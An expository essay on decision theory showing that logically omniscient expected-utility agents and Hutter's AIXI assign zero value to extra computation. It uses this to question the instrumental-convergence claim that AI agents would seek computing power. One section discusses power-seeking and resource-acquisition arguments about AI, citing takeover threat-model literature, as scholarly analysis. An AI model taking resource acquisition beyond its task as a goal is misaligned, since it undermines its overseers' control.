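# Why idealized agent models assign no value to extra computation

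## Expected-utility agents, logical omniscience and instrumental goals

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. In its standard model, an agent gives each possible outcome of an action a probability and a number for how good it is, then takes the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists all use this model, and much of the mathematical work on what artificial agents would do starts from it. The agent is idealized in that it has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it believes, including the answer to every sum and puzzle. It gains nothing by thinking for longer, so it has no use for a computer to think with. According to a well-known argument about artificial intelligence, agents with almost any goal would want to think better and would want computing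 power for that purpose. This cannot be true of an agent that has already drawn every conclusion.

### Choosing by expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the model with a walker who has two actions open to her: take an umbrella or leave it at home. She gives rain a probability of 0.6. With the umbrella she stays dry but has something to carry, and she rates that outcome at 5 whatever the weather. Without it she either gets wet, which she rates at 0, or walks dry with her hands free, which she rates at 10. These ratings are her utilities. The expected utility of an action $A$ is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

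$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so she takes it.

An expected-utility agent assigns probabilities and utilities to outcomes and always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the walker minds the rain less and rates the same three outcomes at 4, 2 and 8, she still ranks them in the same order, but she now leaves the umbrella, because leaving it has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4. The same rule applies whatever the agent cares about, whether that is money, other people's welfare or the number of paperclips in existence.

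The formula also has no term for the work of applying it. That work is trivial for the walker, who has two actions and two kinds of weather to consider, but not for a whole life, which the full theory covers. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) treated a series of decisions as a single decision. The person chooses a complete plan at the outset, with an instruction for every contingency, and then only carries it out. Savage named this the "Look before you leap" principle and called it "utterly ridiculous" if taken to its extreme, because no human being could do anything resembling the task. He still based his theory on it, and proposed applying it to problems small enough for it to work.

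### Certainty about everything that follows

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent is certain of every logical and mathematical consequence of what it is certain of. It follows in a few lines from the ordinary rules of probability, so decision theorists do not usually add it as a separate premise.

Suppose that probabilities attach to sentences. The rules are that no probability is negative, that every logical truth has probability 1, and that if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Since "$B$ or not $B$" is a logical truth, $P(B) + P(\text{not } B) = 1$, and no sentence can have a probability above 1. Now let $A$ entail $B$. Then $A$ and "not $B$" cannot both be true, so

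$$P(A) + P(\text{not } B) \le 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad P(A) \le P(B).$$

If a statement $A$ entails a statement $B$, then $A$ cannot be more probable than $B$. So if the agent is certain of $A$, meaning $P(A) = 1$, then $P(B) = 1$ too. If two statements entail each other, their probabilities are equal, however different they look and however long the proof that connects them.

An agent that obeys the rules of probability knows the result of any calculation whose inputs it knows. For example, if it is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and certain that a floor has 17 rows of 23 tiles, it is also certain that the floor has 391 tiles, because those facts entail it. This holds however hard the calculation is, so an agent given two numbers of a thousand digits each is already certain of their product.

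Many theorists attach probabilities to propositions instead of sentences, and take a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it holds. An ideal agent is still certain of every logical truth on this approach. Elga and Rayo (2021) point out in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that the solution to a logic puzzle holds in every possible world, so it is the same set of worlds as any other necessary truth and also has probability 1.

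Savage included the complete decimal expansion of π in a list of things a person might be uncertain about, along with the freshness of an egg and the temperature in Chicago. He called its inclusion "a little anomalous", since a person could find out anything about π by thinking hard enough. Someone who believed everything that the axioms of mathematics imply could state the ten-thousandth digit on demand, and Savage wrote that the study of mathematics would be "superfluous" for that person.

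A logically omniscient agent can still be uncertain about the world. The walker with the umbrella may not know whether it will rain, because the weather does not follow from anything she is certain of. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) distinguishes this kind of ignorance, which comes from missing data, from that of a person who has all the data that settle a question but lacks the reasoning ability to settle it. Standard decision theory can represent only the first kind.

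Elga and Rayo show that we cannot relax the assumption of logical omniscience by requiring a single assignment of probabilities to respect only the obvious entailments. Some such requirement does seem right, since someone who thinks "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny" has made a mistake that lack of time doesn't excuse. But if an agent respects each step of a long proof in which every step is obvious, then $P(A_1) \le P(A_2) \le \dots \le P(A_n)$, so it also respects the entailment from the first line to the last, which may be far from obvious. A theory of agents that reason well but not perfectly therefore needs more than a single assignment of probabilities.

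### What chess players do not know

Chess shows how far this agent is from any person. The game has no dice and no hidden cards. Both players see the whole board, and the rules tell them everything else there is to know about the game itself. These rules already determine the best way to play. To see why, start from the finished positions, each of which is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and work backwards. If White is to move and at least one move leads to a position already marked as a win for White, mark the present position as a win for White. If every move leads to a win for Black, mark it as a win for Black. In the remaining cases mark it as a draw. Do the same for Black with the colours exchanged. Since the rules on draws keep a game from running on for ever, the marking eventually reaches the opening position, and that position must carry one of the three labels. (Writers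 often credit this theorem to Ernst Zermelo, but MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* counts it among the things he did not prove.)

Nobody knows which label it is. The procedure is simple to describe, but there are far too many positions for anyone to carry it out. Grandmasters and chess programs examine a tiny part of the tree and judge the rest by experience or rules of thumb.

A logically omniscient player who knew the rules would know the label of every position before the game began. It would not search for a good move, because searching is a way to find out what follows from the rules, and it would already know all of that. It might still not know what mistakes a particular opponent tends to make, because those depend on the opponent and don't follow from the rules.

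The human player's failure is harder to describe than a lack of information. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a player who fails to see a threat even though he knows how the opposing bishop moves and where it stands. Explaining the threat to him gives him no new information, because he already knew the facts but had not "put it together", in Schwarz's phrase. Schwarz thinks a good account of such failures has to describe how an agent stores and retrieves what it knows, and he is critical of proposals that merely permit uncertainty about necessary truths.

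Every physical reasoner, such as a person or a chess program, is a bounded agent, meaning that limits on its computing time, memory or speed restrict the choices it can make. Standard theory can leave a bounded agent without usable advice even in a very small problem. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π. The standard recommendation is to work out the digit and take the bet if it is 1. This is correct, but probably no one will ever be able to follow it. A sensible person who cannot predict the digit treats it as a coin toss, values the bet at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. This reasoning is easy to accept, but it assigns probability one half to the claim that the digit is 1. That claim is either a mathematical truth or a mathematical falsehood,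 so the rules of probability allow only 1 or 0.

The idealization can still be useful as a standard, even if no one meets it. Savage mainly used his axioms to check his own decisions for consistency, as people use logic to find contradictions among their beliefs. Problems arise when theorists read the standard as a description of what some agent will do. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) makes the related complaint that Savage restricted his theory to what he called small worlds, but later Bayesians treat it as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

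### Goals that many agents would share

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. A convergent instrumental goal is useful for achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, people want money for very different ends. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that such goals let us predict something about an intelligent agent without knowing its final goals, since an agent built to count grains of sand and one built to make paperclips would share some instrumental goals. Lists of these goals usually include cognitive enhancement, which means improving the agent's own reasoning through better methods or more computing power, and resource acquisition, where the resources include computers. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists much the same pair under the names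 self-improvement and resource acquisition.

### The puzzle

Bostrom expects agents to seek cognitive enhancement because better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make an agent more likely to reach its goals. This argument is hardly controversial for people, but it fails for the textbook expected-utility agent, whose reasoning has no room to improve. The usual formal model of a rational agent therefore gives it no reason to seek cognitive enhancement, even though this is one of the goals that rational agents are supposed to share.

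A story from Elga and Rayo illustrates the conflict. Professor Moriarty has set John Watson a hard logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson gives the right answer by noon. Seconds before noon, the answer is on a note within easy reach, and looking at it would take only slight effort. Obviously Watson may look. Yet if his beliefs obey the rules of probability, he is already certain of the answer, so he gains nothing from the note, and the effort makes looking the worse choice. The same reasoning applies if the note is replaced with a pocket computer that could solve the problem in a second, or with a warehouse full of computers.

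Some recent, more careful statements about resources avoid this difficulty by claiming less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a short proof that if an agent gains new options, and its old ones keep their value and require nothing extra to keep, then the best expected value it can attain does not fall. The paper notes that this value need not rise either, and it does not rise when a logically omniscient agent receives a free computer to think with. The claim that more computing power would do no harm is much weaker than the claim that agents will go out of their way to get it, and it gives an agent no reason to pay for the hardware. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts compute among the all-purpose resources, together with money and energy, insofar as it makes an agent more effective at pursuing whatever ends it has. Computing power that would only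 serve for thinking does not meet that condition for an agent that has nothing left to work out.

Every real machine is a bounded agent, and the informal argument that such agents have reason to want computing power may well be right. But showing that a system approximates an expected-utility agent does not establish that it wants to reason better, because the theory of expected-utility agents assigns no value to extra computation. The same problem arises with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that weighs every computable environment and plans perfectly, because AIXI has no computing limits to overcome.

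The puzzle concerns computation for deliberation, which an agent uses to decide what to do. It leaves aside computation as a productive resource, which an agent wants for its effects in the world rather than for what the agent learns from it. Bostrom's examples include both, with computers that calculate better ways to use resources and computers that run simulated lives. An omniscient agent whose goals called for simulated lives would need computers to run them as much as any other agent would.

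## The value of information, and why a computation carries none for an omniscient agent

A short calculation proves that an omniscient agent gains nothing from using a computer to think. The calculation uses the value of information, a quantity from decision analysis that measures how much an agent should pay to learn an answer before it acts.

### What an observation is worth

The walker with the umbrella gives rain a probability of 0.6, and her best choice is to take the umbrella, which has an expected utility of 5. Suppose she can first look at a forecast that is always right. If it predicts rain, she takes the umbrella and gets 5. If it predicts a dry day, she leaves the umbrella and gets 10. Before looking, she gives these two forecasts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so her expected utility from looking first and then choosing is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 10 = 7$. The forecast is worth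 $7 - 5 = 2$ to her, and she should look at it if looking lowers her utility by less than 2.

In general, the value of information is the expected utility of choosing after an observation minus the expected utility of choosing without it:

$$VOI = E_o\Big[\max_a E(U \mid a, o)\Big] - \max_a E(U \mid a)$$

Here $a$ runs over the available actions and $o$ over the possible observations. $E(U \mid a, o)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ after the agent updates on observation $o$. The outer average, $E_o$, weights each observation by the agent's current probability for it. The result is a gross value, and the agent has to subtract the utility lost in making the observation to get the net value.

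In the first term the agent picks an action for each observation, while in the second it picks one action for all of them. An observation therefore has value only if it might change what the agent does. (I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility rests on the same comparison.) Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is zero if every result would lead to the same action, or if the agent is already certain of the result. The walker gains nothing from a report on exchange rates because it would not affect her decision about the umbrella. An omniscient agent gains nothing from a computation because it is already certain of the result.

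Ronald Howard set out the economics of such calculations in *Information Value Theory* (1966), but the idea is older. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) traces the definition to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, who asked why we prefer probabilities based on more data. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages he never published. David Blackwell, Savage and Good all published versions between 1951 and 1967. Most later discussion is about the theorem, but Pettigrew thinks the definition was the real contribution.

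### A program whose output is already certain

Now let the observation be the output of a computer program. An omniscient agent is certain that a machine will run program $p$ on input $x$ if asked to, and it is deciding whether to run it before acting. Suppose that the program would print $y$. It would get there in a finite number of steps, and the rules of the programming language determine each step from the one before. The output therefore follows from things the agent is already certain of, and the rest of the proof is short:

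1. The agent gives the output $y$ probability 1 and every other output probability 0.
2. Conditioning on something that has probability 1 changes no other probability. For any claim $s$ about the world, $P(s \mid y) = P(s \text{ and } y)/P(y) = P(s)$.
3. The expected utility of every action stays the same: $E(U \mid a, y) = E(U \mid a)$.
4. The average over observations has a single term with weight 1, so $VOI = \max_a E(U \mid a, y) - \max_a E(U \mid a) = 0$.

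If the run uses resources worth $c$, its net value is $-c$. The proof also covers programs that never stop. An agent can watch a program for only finitely many steps, and the program's state after those steps follows from what the agent is certain of, just as a printed output does.

Pettigrew treats gathering no evidence as a special case of gathering evidence, in which the agent learns a tautology whatever the world is like. For an omniscient agent, running the program is such a case, so it is equivalent to doing nothing, apart from the resources it uses.

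When an omniscient agent runs a program, its probabilities stay the same, so it picks the same action and gets the same utility in every possible state of the world (as long as it breaks ties in the same way as before). The value of running it is therefore zero in every state, not just on average. Information that is worth having, by contrast, can still turn out badly, as one of Pettigrew's examples shows. Someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. She rates staying indoors at 8, and going out at 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so she plans to stay in. If she then learns that it isn't raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10 and she goes. But if it is windy, she gets 6 instead of 8.

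The proof requires only that the agent's choices depend on nothing besides its probabilities, its utilities and the available actions. The agent does not have to maximize expected utility, so the result also holds for agents that follow more cautious rules, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes.

It also matters little how the agent revises its beliefs. Skyrms considers a very loose kind of learning, which includes thinking about a subject for a while without observing anything. He requires only that the person regards the coming change of mind as learning. In particular, her current probability for any claim must equal the average of the probabilities she might have afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Most people can meet this condition and still expect to change their minds, because they don't know where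 their thinking will lead. But an omniscient agent that knows its own program knows where its thinking will lead, because that thinking is a computation. It has only one possible result to average over, so its current opinion must already equal the one it would reach.

### A bet on a digit of π

Suppose a bet costs 2 and pays 10 if a certain distant digit of π is 7, and let utility equal money. An agent that cannot work out the digit has no reason to favour any of the ten possibilities, so it gives 7 a probability of 1/10. The bet has an expected utility of $0.1 \times 10 - 2 = -1$. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so the agent declines.

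Now let the agent compute the digit before it decides. It gives a probability of 0.1 to finding a 7, in which case it will take the bet and gain $10 - 2 = 8$. Otherwise it will decline and get 0. The formula gives

$$VOI = (0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 0) - 0 = 0.8,$$

so the agent should pay anything up to 0.8 for the computation. If it can rent a computer for 0.5, it comes out ahead by 0.3 on average. If the computer costs 1, it should decline both the computer and the bet.

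The value of the computation varies with the price of the bet, although the digit is equally hard to compute in every case:

| Price of the bet | Expected utility without computing | Expected utility after computing | Value of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price below 1, the agent would take the bet without the computation, so computing the digit lets it avoid losing the stake in the nine cases out of ten where the digit isn't 7. At a price between 1 and 10, it would otherwise decline, so the computation lets it profit in the one case in ten where the digit is 7. The computation is most valuable at a price of exactly 1, where the agent would otherwise be indifferent between betting and declining. At a price of 10, even a winning bet brings no profit, so the computation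 is worth nothing even though the agent doesn't know the digit.

An omniscient agent already knows the digit, so the computation changes neither its valuation of the bet nor its decision. If the digit is 7, the agent values the bet at 8 and accepts it. Otherwise, it values the bet at −2 and declines it. The computation is therefore worth 0 whatever the digit is, and this holds for every price in the table.

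An observer who can't work out the digit, and who gives 7 a probability of 1/10, still expects the omniscient agent to make 0.8 from the offer of the bet. The observer would expect the ordinary agent to make the same amount if someone gave it a free computer. In the idealized model, the agent has this benefit from the start, so further computation can't supply it.

Savage was unsure whether his theory could account for the cost of thinking in bets of this kind, or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking later took up the problem. A person who wanted to comply fully with the theory would have to compute the digit even if the computing cost more than the prize. So an agent that already meets the theory's standard should pay nothing for the computer, while a person who falls short of it would have to pay any price. Neither gets the reasonable advice, which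 is to pay up to 0.8.

### The four premises

The proof that computation has no value depends on four premises:

- The agent is logically omniscient (its beliefs are closed under logic).
- The agent knows which program will run and on which input.
- Apart from its cost, running the program has no effect except to tell the agent the output.
- The agent can choose from the same policies however much computing power it has, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation.

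If any one of these fails, a computation or a computer can be valuable to the agent. Why it is valuable depends on which one fails, but only a failure of logical closure gives the agent a reason to think better.

Closure fails for the ordinary agent in the π bet, which is certain of the definition of π but uncertain about a digit that follows from it. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, give another example, in which someone has to say whether a number below $2^{40}$ is prime. A correct answer is worth 10, and passing is worth 1. She has to choose a program to settle the question within a time limit. If she thinks primes and non-primes are equally likely, her best program is probably worth little more than 1, because it will often have to pass. If someone tells her which program is always right, she can expect 10, so this information is worth close to 9. If the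 number is instead equally likely to be any number below $2^{40}$, a program that always answers "not prime" is already worth nearly 10, and the information adds little. An omniscient agent would already know which program was right.

To get these values, Halpern and Pass had to allow "impossible" states, in which a composite number counts as prime. Without such states the person has nothing to be uncertain about, and the formula gives zero again. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, a thesis by Sezener (2018), similarly describes the value of a computation to a bounded agent as Howard's value of information applied to something the agent learns by thinking. The agent may also need further computation to work out what a computation is worth, since, as Halpern and Pass point out in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), calculating probabilities takes computation too.

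Even an omniscient agent can learn from a computer if it doesn't know the input. Suppose a stranger picks a position at random from the first million digits of π, keeps it secret and offers the same bet on the digit there. The omniscient agent knows all million digits, but not which one the bet is about. About a tenth of them are 7s, so it gives the bet an expected utility of about −1, as the ordinary agent did. If a machine has the stranger's position and can print the digit, the printout is worth about 0.8. But the agent learns from it only about the stranger's choice. A slip of paper with the position on it would be worth just as much, and once the agent had the slip, the machine would be worth nothing to it. The output is ordinary evidence, like a thermometer reading, and the agent values the machine as a way of finding out the input. Similarly, if the machine might be faulty, the agent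 can learn something about the machine's state from an unexpected output, but nothing new about arithmetic.

The premise about other effects has a counterpart in Skyrms's discussion of experiments, where he points out that the usual proof assumes that an experiment doesn't change the situation it is about. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it, and he lights it to make sure it is dry, which uses it up. Running a program can also change the situation, sometimes for the better. If the bookmaker in the π bet pays out only to customers who bring a printout of the full calculation, then an omniscient agent that knows the digit is 7 would pay up to 8 for the use of a computer, because it needs the printout even though it would learn nothing from the calculation.

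The remaining premise, that computing power does not affect which policies are open to the agent, is easy to overlook because the value-of-information formula has the same set of actions in both terms. Suppose instead that a faster computer enlarges the set from $A$ to $A'$. The computer is then worth

$$\max_{a \in A'} E(U \mid a) - \max_{a \in A} E(U \mid a),$$

which can be positive even though none of the agent's beliefs have changed.

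Halpern and Pass give the example of a safe containing a secret number between 1 and 1,000, which is worth \$1,000,000 to anyone who learns it. The lock has a combination of 40 binary digits, and they ask how much someone should pay for the first 20. People would obviously pay something, since knowing those digits cuts the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. Yet on the usual calculation the digits seem to be worth nothing, because they do not make any of the 1,000 numbers more likely. Halpern and Pass get a sensible answer by limiting the person to programs that try at most $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. Knowing the first 20 digits then raises the chance of opening the safe from one in $2^{20}$ to certainty, and the value of the attempt from about 95 cents to \$1,000,000.

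Logical omniscience would not help with this safe, because the combination doesn't follow from anything the agent knows. An omniscient agent with the same limit on attempts would pay almost \$1,000,000 for the hint, or for a machine fast enough to try every combination. If there were no limit and attempts cost nothing, it would pay nothing for either. Omniscience would help if the secret were instead in an encrypted file the agent had, and only one key turned the file into readable text. The file and the cipher would together determine the key, so an omniscient agent would read the file without trying any keys.

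The same premise can fail when an agent has to choose a program in advance. Halpern and Pass note that if someone already knows which number she will face in the prime-number problem, there is always a very fast program that gives the right answer, because it can just print "yes" or "no". An omniscient agent would know which of the two to use. But suppose an omniscient engineer has to install a program in a device before she knows which numbers it will receive. She knows how every program would behave on every number, but perhaps no program fast enough for the device's chip is right about all of them. She could store the answers in a table, but a table for numbers below $2^{40}$ would need about a trillion entries. She would therefore have a reason to pay for a faster chip or a larger memory, although neither would help her decide anything.

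## AIXI, an agent defined without computing limits

The agents in the examples so far were given their probabilities. AIXI is a more complete model because its definition also specifies where the probabilities come from. It models an agent that has to act in a world it knows nothing about. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) assumes the agent has unlimited computing power and notes that this doesn't make the problem trivial. Unlimited computing power would be enough to play chess perfectly, but not to drive a car, because nobody has stated exactly what the problem of driving is. AIXI is Hutter's proposal for stating such problems exactly.

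### The action equation

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$ and the environment replies with a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a number $r_k$, the reward. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as possible up to a final cycle $m$. It chooses its action by this rule:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

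The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that takes in actions and returns percepts, so it is a complete hypothesis about how the environment works. The last sum covers every program that returns exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. Hutter took this preference for short programs, a precise form of Occam's razor, from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

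AIXI learns by eliminating programs. At cycle $k$, the sum permanently excludes any program that would have returned percepts different from those AIXI received in earlier cycles.

The alternating maxima and sums represent AIXI's planning. Each sum averages over the environment's possible replies, weighting each reply by the programs that would give it, and each maximum picks the best action after the reply arrives. The result is a plan with a response to every contingency, a task Savage thought ridiculous for a human being. If there are two actions and two percepts in each cycle, a plan for 100 cycles has to cover $4^{100}$ possible histories, or about $10^{60}$. For each history, AIXI needs the total weight of infinitely many programs.

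The number $m$ sets the horizon, or how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would play chess badly, because the reward comes at the end of the game. In many later treatments, the agent runs forever and gives less weight to more distant rewards.

### Thinking takes no time

The equation contains rewards, percepts and program lengths, but no term for the computation needed to evaluate it. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines (simple idealized computers) that share two tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action, then the environment reads it and writes a percept for the agent to read. The environment cannot continue until the action is written, so even if the agent took a billion years to choose it, the delay would not affect any program $q$. An environment can include a chess clock, but the clock can advance only from one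 cycle to the next, so it cannot measure the time AIXI spends computing between cycles.

A program's running time does not affect the weight AIXI gives it. A program that would need longer than the age of the universe to produce its first percept has the same weight as a fast program of the same length.

Hutter illustrates this with a message in RSA encryption, where the public key is the product of two large primes and anyone who can find the primes can read the message. Finding them takes far too long in practice, but the instruction to factor the key and then decrypt is a very short program. AIXI therefore needs only a little experience to learn it, and AIXI's definition ignores the time that factoring takes. Hutter considers it one of the key insights behind an elegant theory that learning from little data can be treated separately from computing quickly.

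AIXI gains nothing from a faster computer to think with, because it already has the result of every computation that could affect its choice.

### What AIXI can be uncertain about

This is not quite logical omniscience as defined earlier, because AIXI assigns probabilities to percepts, not sentences. Hutter says that it reasons about how the environment will behave, not about true and false statements. For example, AIXI has no probability for the sentence "the trillionth digit of π is 7", but it can calculate the probability of seeing a 7 on a screen by adding up the weights of the programs that would show one.

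That sum is exact and accounts for what every program would do, including whether the program would ever return another percept, which no algorithm can determine in general. AIXI can therefore be unsure which program it is dealing with, but not what a particular program would do.

AIXI can assign value to a calculator in the bet on a digit of π, which costs 2 and pays 10 if the digit is 7. Suppose only two programs still fit what AIXI has seen, and they have equal weight. In one, the bet is about a digit of π, which is 7, and in the other it is about the digit of $e$ in the same place, which is 3. A calculator in the environment can display the relevant digit before the agent decides. AIXI expects $0.5 \times 10 - 2 = 3$ from accepting at once. If it uses the calculator first, it will accept after a 7 and decline after a 3, so it expects $0.5 \times 8 = 4$, which makes the calculator worth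 1.

As with the stranger's secret position in π, the display is evidence only about the environment, specifically about which program AIXI is facing. If the π program has a share $w \geq 0.2$ of the total weight, the calculator is worth $2(1-w)$. This is 0.02 when $w$ is 0.99, and zero once the π program is the only one left.

AIXI can still lose a great deal of reward because it is uncertain about its environment. Hutter describes two environments in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and the other leads to 0 forever. The environments differ in which action is the good one. AIXI has no evidence before the first cycle about which environment it is in, so a bigger computer would not help.

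### An upgrade that no hypothesis can describe

AIXI would place no value on better reasoning even if its reasoning had room to improve, because the programs $q$ describe only the environment's side. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are separate machines, each with a work tape that the other can't reach. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world. AIXI's policy is fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They mention a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

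Suppose that one of AIXI's actions is to buy itself a faster processor. Whether it buys or declines, its plan maximizes over all later actions, so AIXI plans as though its later choices will be the best possible. The purchase can make a difference only through the percepts that follow it. If the only difference in those percepts is a bill, buying is worse than declining by the amount of the bill.

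No program $q$ can represent the agent choosing better after the purchase, because no part of $q$ represents how the agent chooses. For the same reason, AIXI cannot represent damage to its processor making it choose worse. It can represent damage that ends its rewards or makes the environment ignore its actions, because those effects appear in its percepts. It can also assign value to a computer that does profitable work in the environment.

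*Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) lists separate criticisms of AIXI for its boundary between agent and hardware and for its poor treatment of limited resources. The two are separate because some variants of AIXI limit computing but keep the boundary, while others soften the boundary without limiting computing.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, a larger program could contain a copy of it and use the copy to predict each action. This larger program could be an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what the copy predicts, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first does something else.

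Since this environment is a program, it has some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's mixture. AIXI always does what the copy predicts, so it never receives any reward, and over time its expected reward from following the predictions falls towards zero. But departing from the prediction always has an expected value of at least $w$ (on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1). Once the value of following the predictions drops below $w$, AIXI must depart from them, which contradicts the assumption that the copy predicts it correctly.

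Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is not even limit computable, a weaker condition than computability. A function is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) had described AIXI as "only limit-computable".

One obstacle is ties between actions. A program can discover that one action is better than another by estimating both values closely enough, but if the values are equal, no finite amount of precision will confirm that they are equal. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any policy whose value is always within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. The other obstacle is that the original definition for an agent with an infinite horizon counts rewards only in histories that never end. Under that definition,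 even the $\varepsilon$-optimal versions of AIXI are not limit computable for some choices of the universal machine that runs the programs. If the definition counts all the rewards the agent receives, there is always an $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI that is limit computable.

The result for exact AIXI is less clear when the definition counts all rewards. The abstract of the journal version, Leike and Hutter (2017), *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, states that AIXI is not limit computable. But the lower bound in the paper's table of results shows only that exact AIXI can be as hard as the halting problem. This doesn't rule out limit computability, because some limit-computable functions are just as hard.

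A program of this kind needs time to get close to the right action, so someone running it would have a good reason to buy more computing power. The agent whose policy it approaches has no such reason. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, and discusses at length how more computing power might move real systems along that continuum. An agent at the endpoint would have no use for more computing power in its own thinking.

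### AIXItl and its fixed bounds

Hutter also defined a computable variant called AIXItl, which has limited computing but the same boundary between agent and environment. Its designer sets the maximum program length $l$, the maximum number of computing steps $t$ per cycle, and the maximum proof length in advance.

AIXItl chooses among programs that are complete policies. Each one reads the history so far and outputs an action, together with a claim about how much reward it will collect. The agent then works as follows:

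1. Before the first cycle, it checks every possible proof up to the maximum length. It keeps the programs of at most $l$ bits for which it finds a proof that they never claim more than their expected reward under AIXI's mixture of environments.
2. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs for up to $t$ steps each. A program that runs out of time gets a claim of zero.
3. It takes the action that comes with the highest claim, reads the environment's reply and starts the next cycle.

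Hutter proves that in every situation the selected program's reward estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the three bounds. AIXItl needs a number of steps proportional to $t \cdot 2^l$ in every cycle, in addition to the time for checking proofs. The factor $2^l$ is large even for short programs, since there are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits. AIXItl can also miss a good policy if there is no short proof that the policy never overestimates its reward.

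More computing could help AIXItl. Larger bounds give it more programs to choose from, so the highest claim in any situation either rises or stays the same. In the encryption example, Hutter notes that AIXItl could factor the key once and for all if it had enough time before the first cycle, but no practical amount of time would suffice.

AIXItl still has no reason to buy a faster processor. None of the steps it repeats in each cycle changes its three bounds, and its actions go only to the environment, which has no access to the bounds. Because the bounds count steps rather than seconds, AIXItl would choose the same action on a faster processor. It would finish each cycle sooner, but the environment waits for the action anyway.

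A candidate program cannot raise its claimed value to reflect a purchase of more computing, because the claim may not exceed the program's expected reward under AIXI's mixture, and no hypothesis in that mixture describes the agent's own computing. If an operator responded to some action by rebuilding the agent with larger bounds, and the rewards then went up, the hypotheses could represent this only as a change in how the environment gives rewards. The person who sets the bounds has a reason to pay for more computing, like the engineer choosing a chip for a device. The agent would have the same reason only if it had a model of its own computing and of how an upgrade would change it.

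### Putting the agent inside its world

An agent whose hypotheses included itself might be able to represent such an upgrade. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, with estimates that never go down. AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that in a world with two AIXI agents, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has the true hypothesis among its own. The usual results about AIXI learning to predict its environment assume that the true hypothesis is included.

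Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs that need no explanation, while joint AIXI uses hypotheses that predict the whole history, including actions, as though one program had produced everything. This can interfere with learning. In one of their examples, the reward always equals the action, which is either 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this pattern, but for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the true rewards shrinks towards zero.

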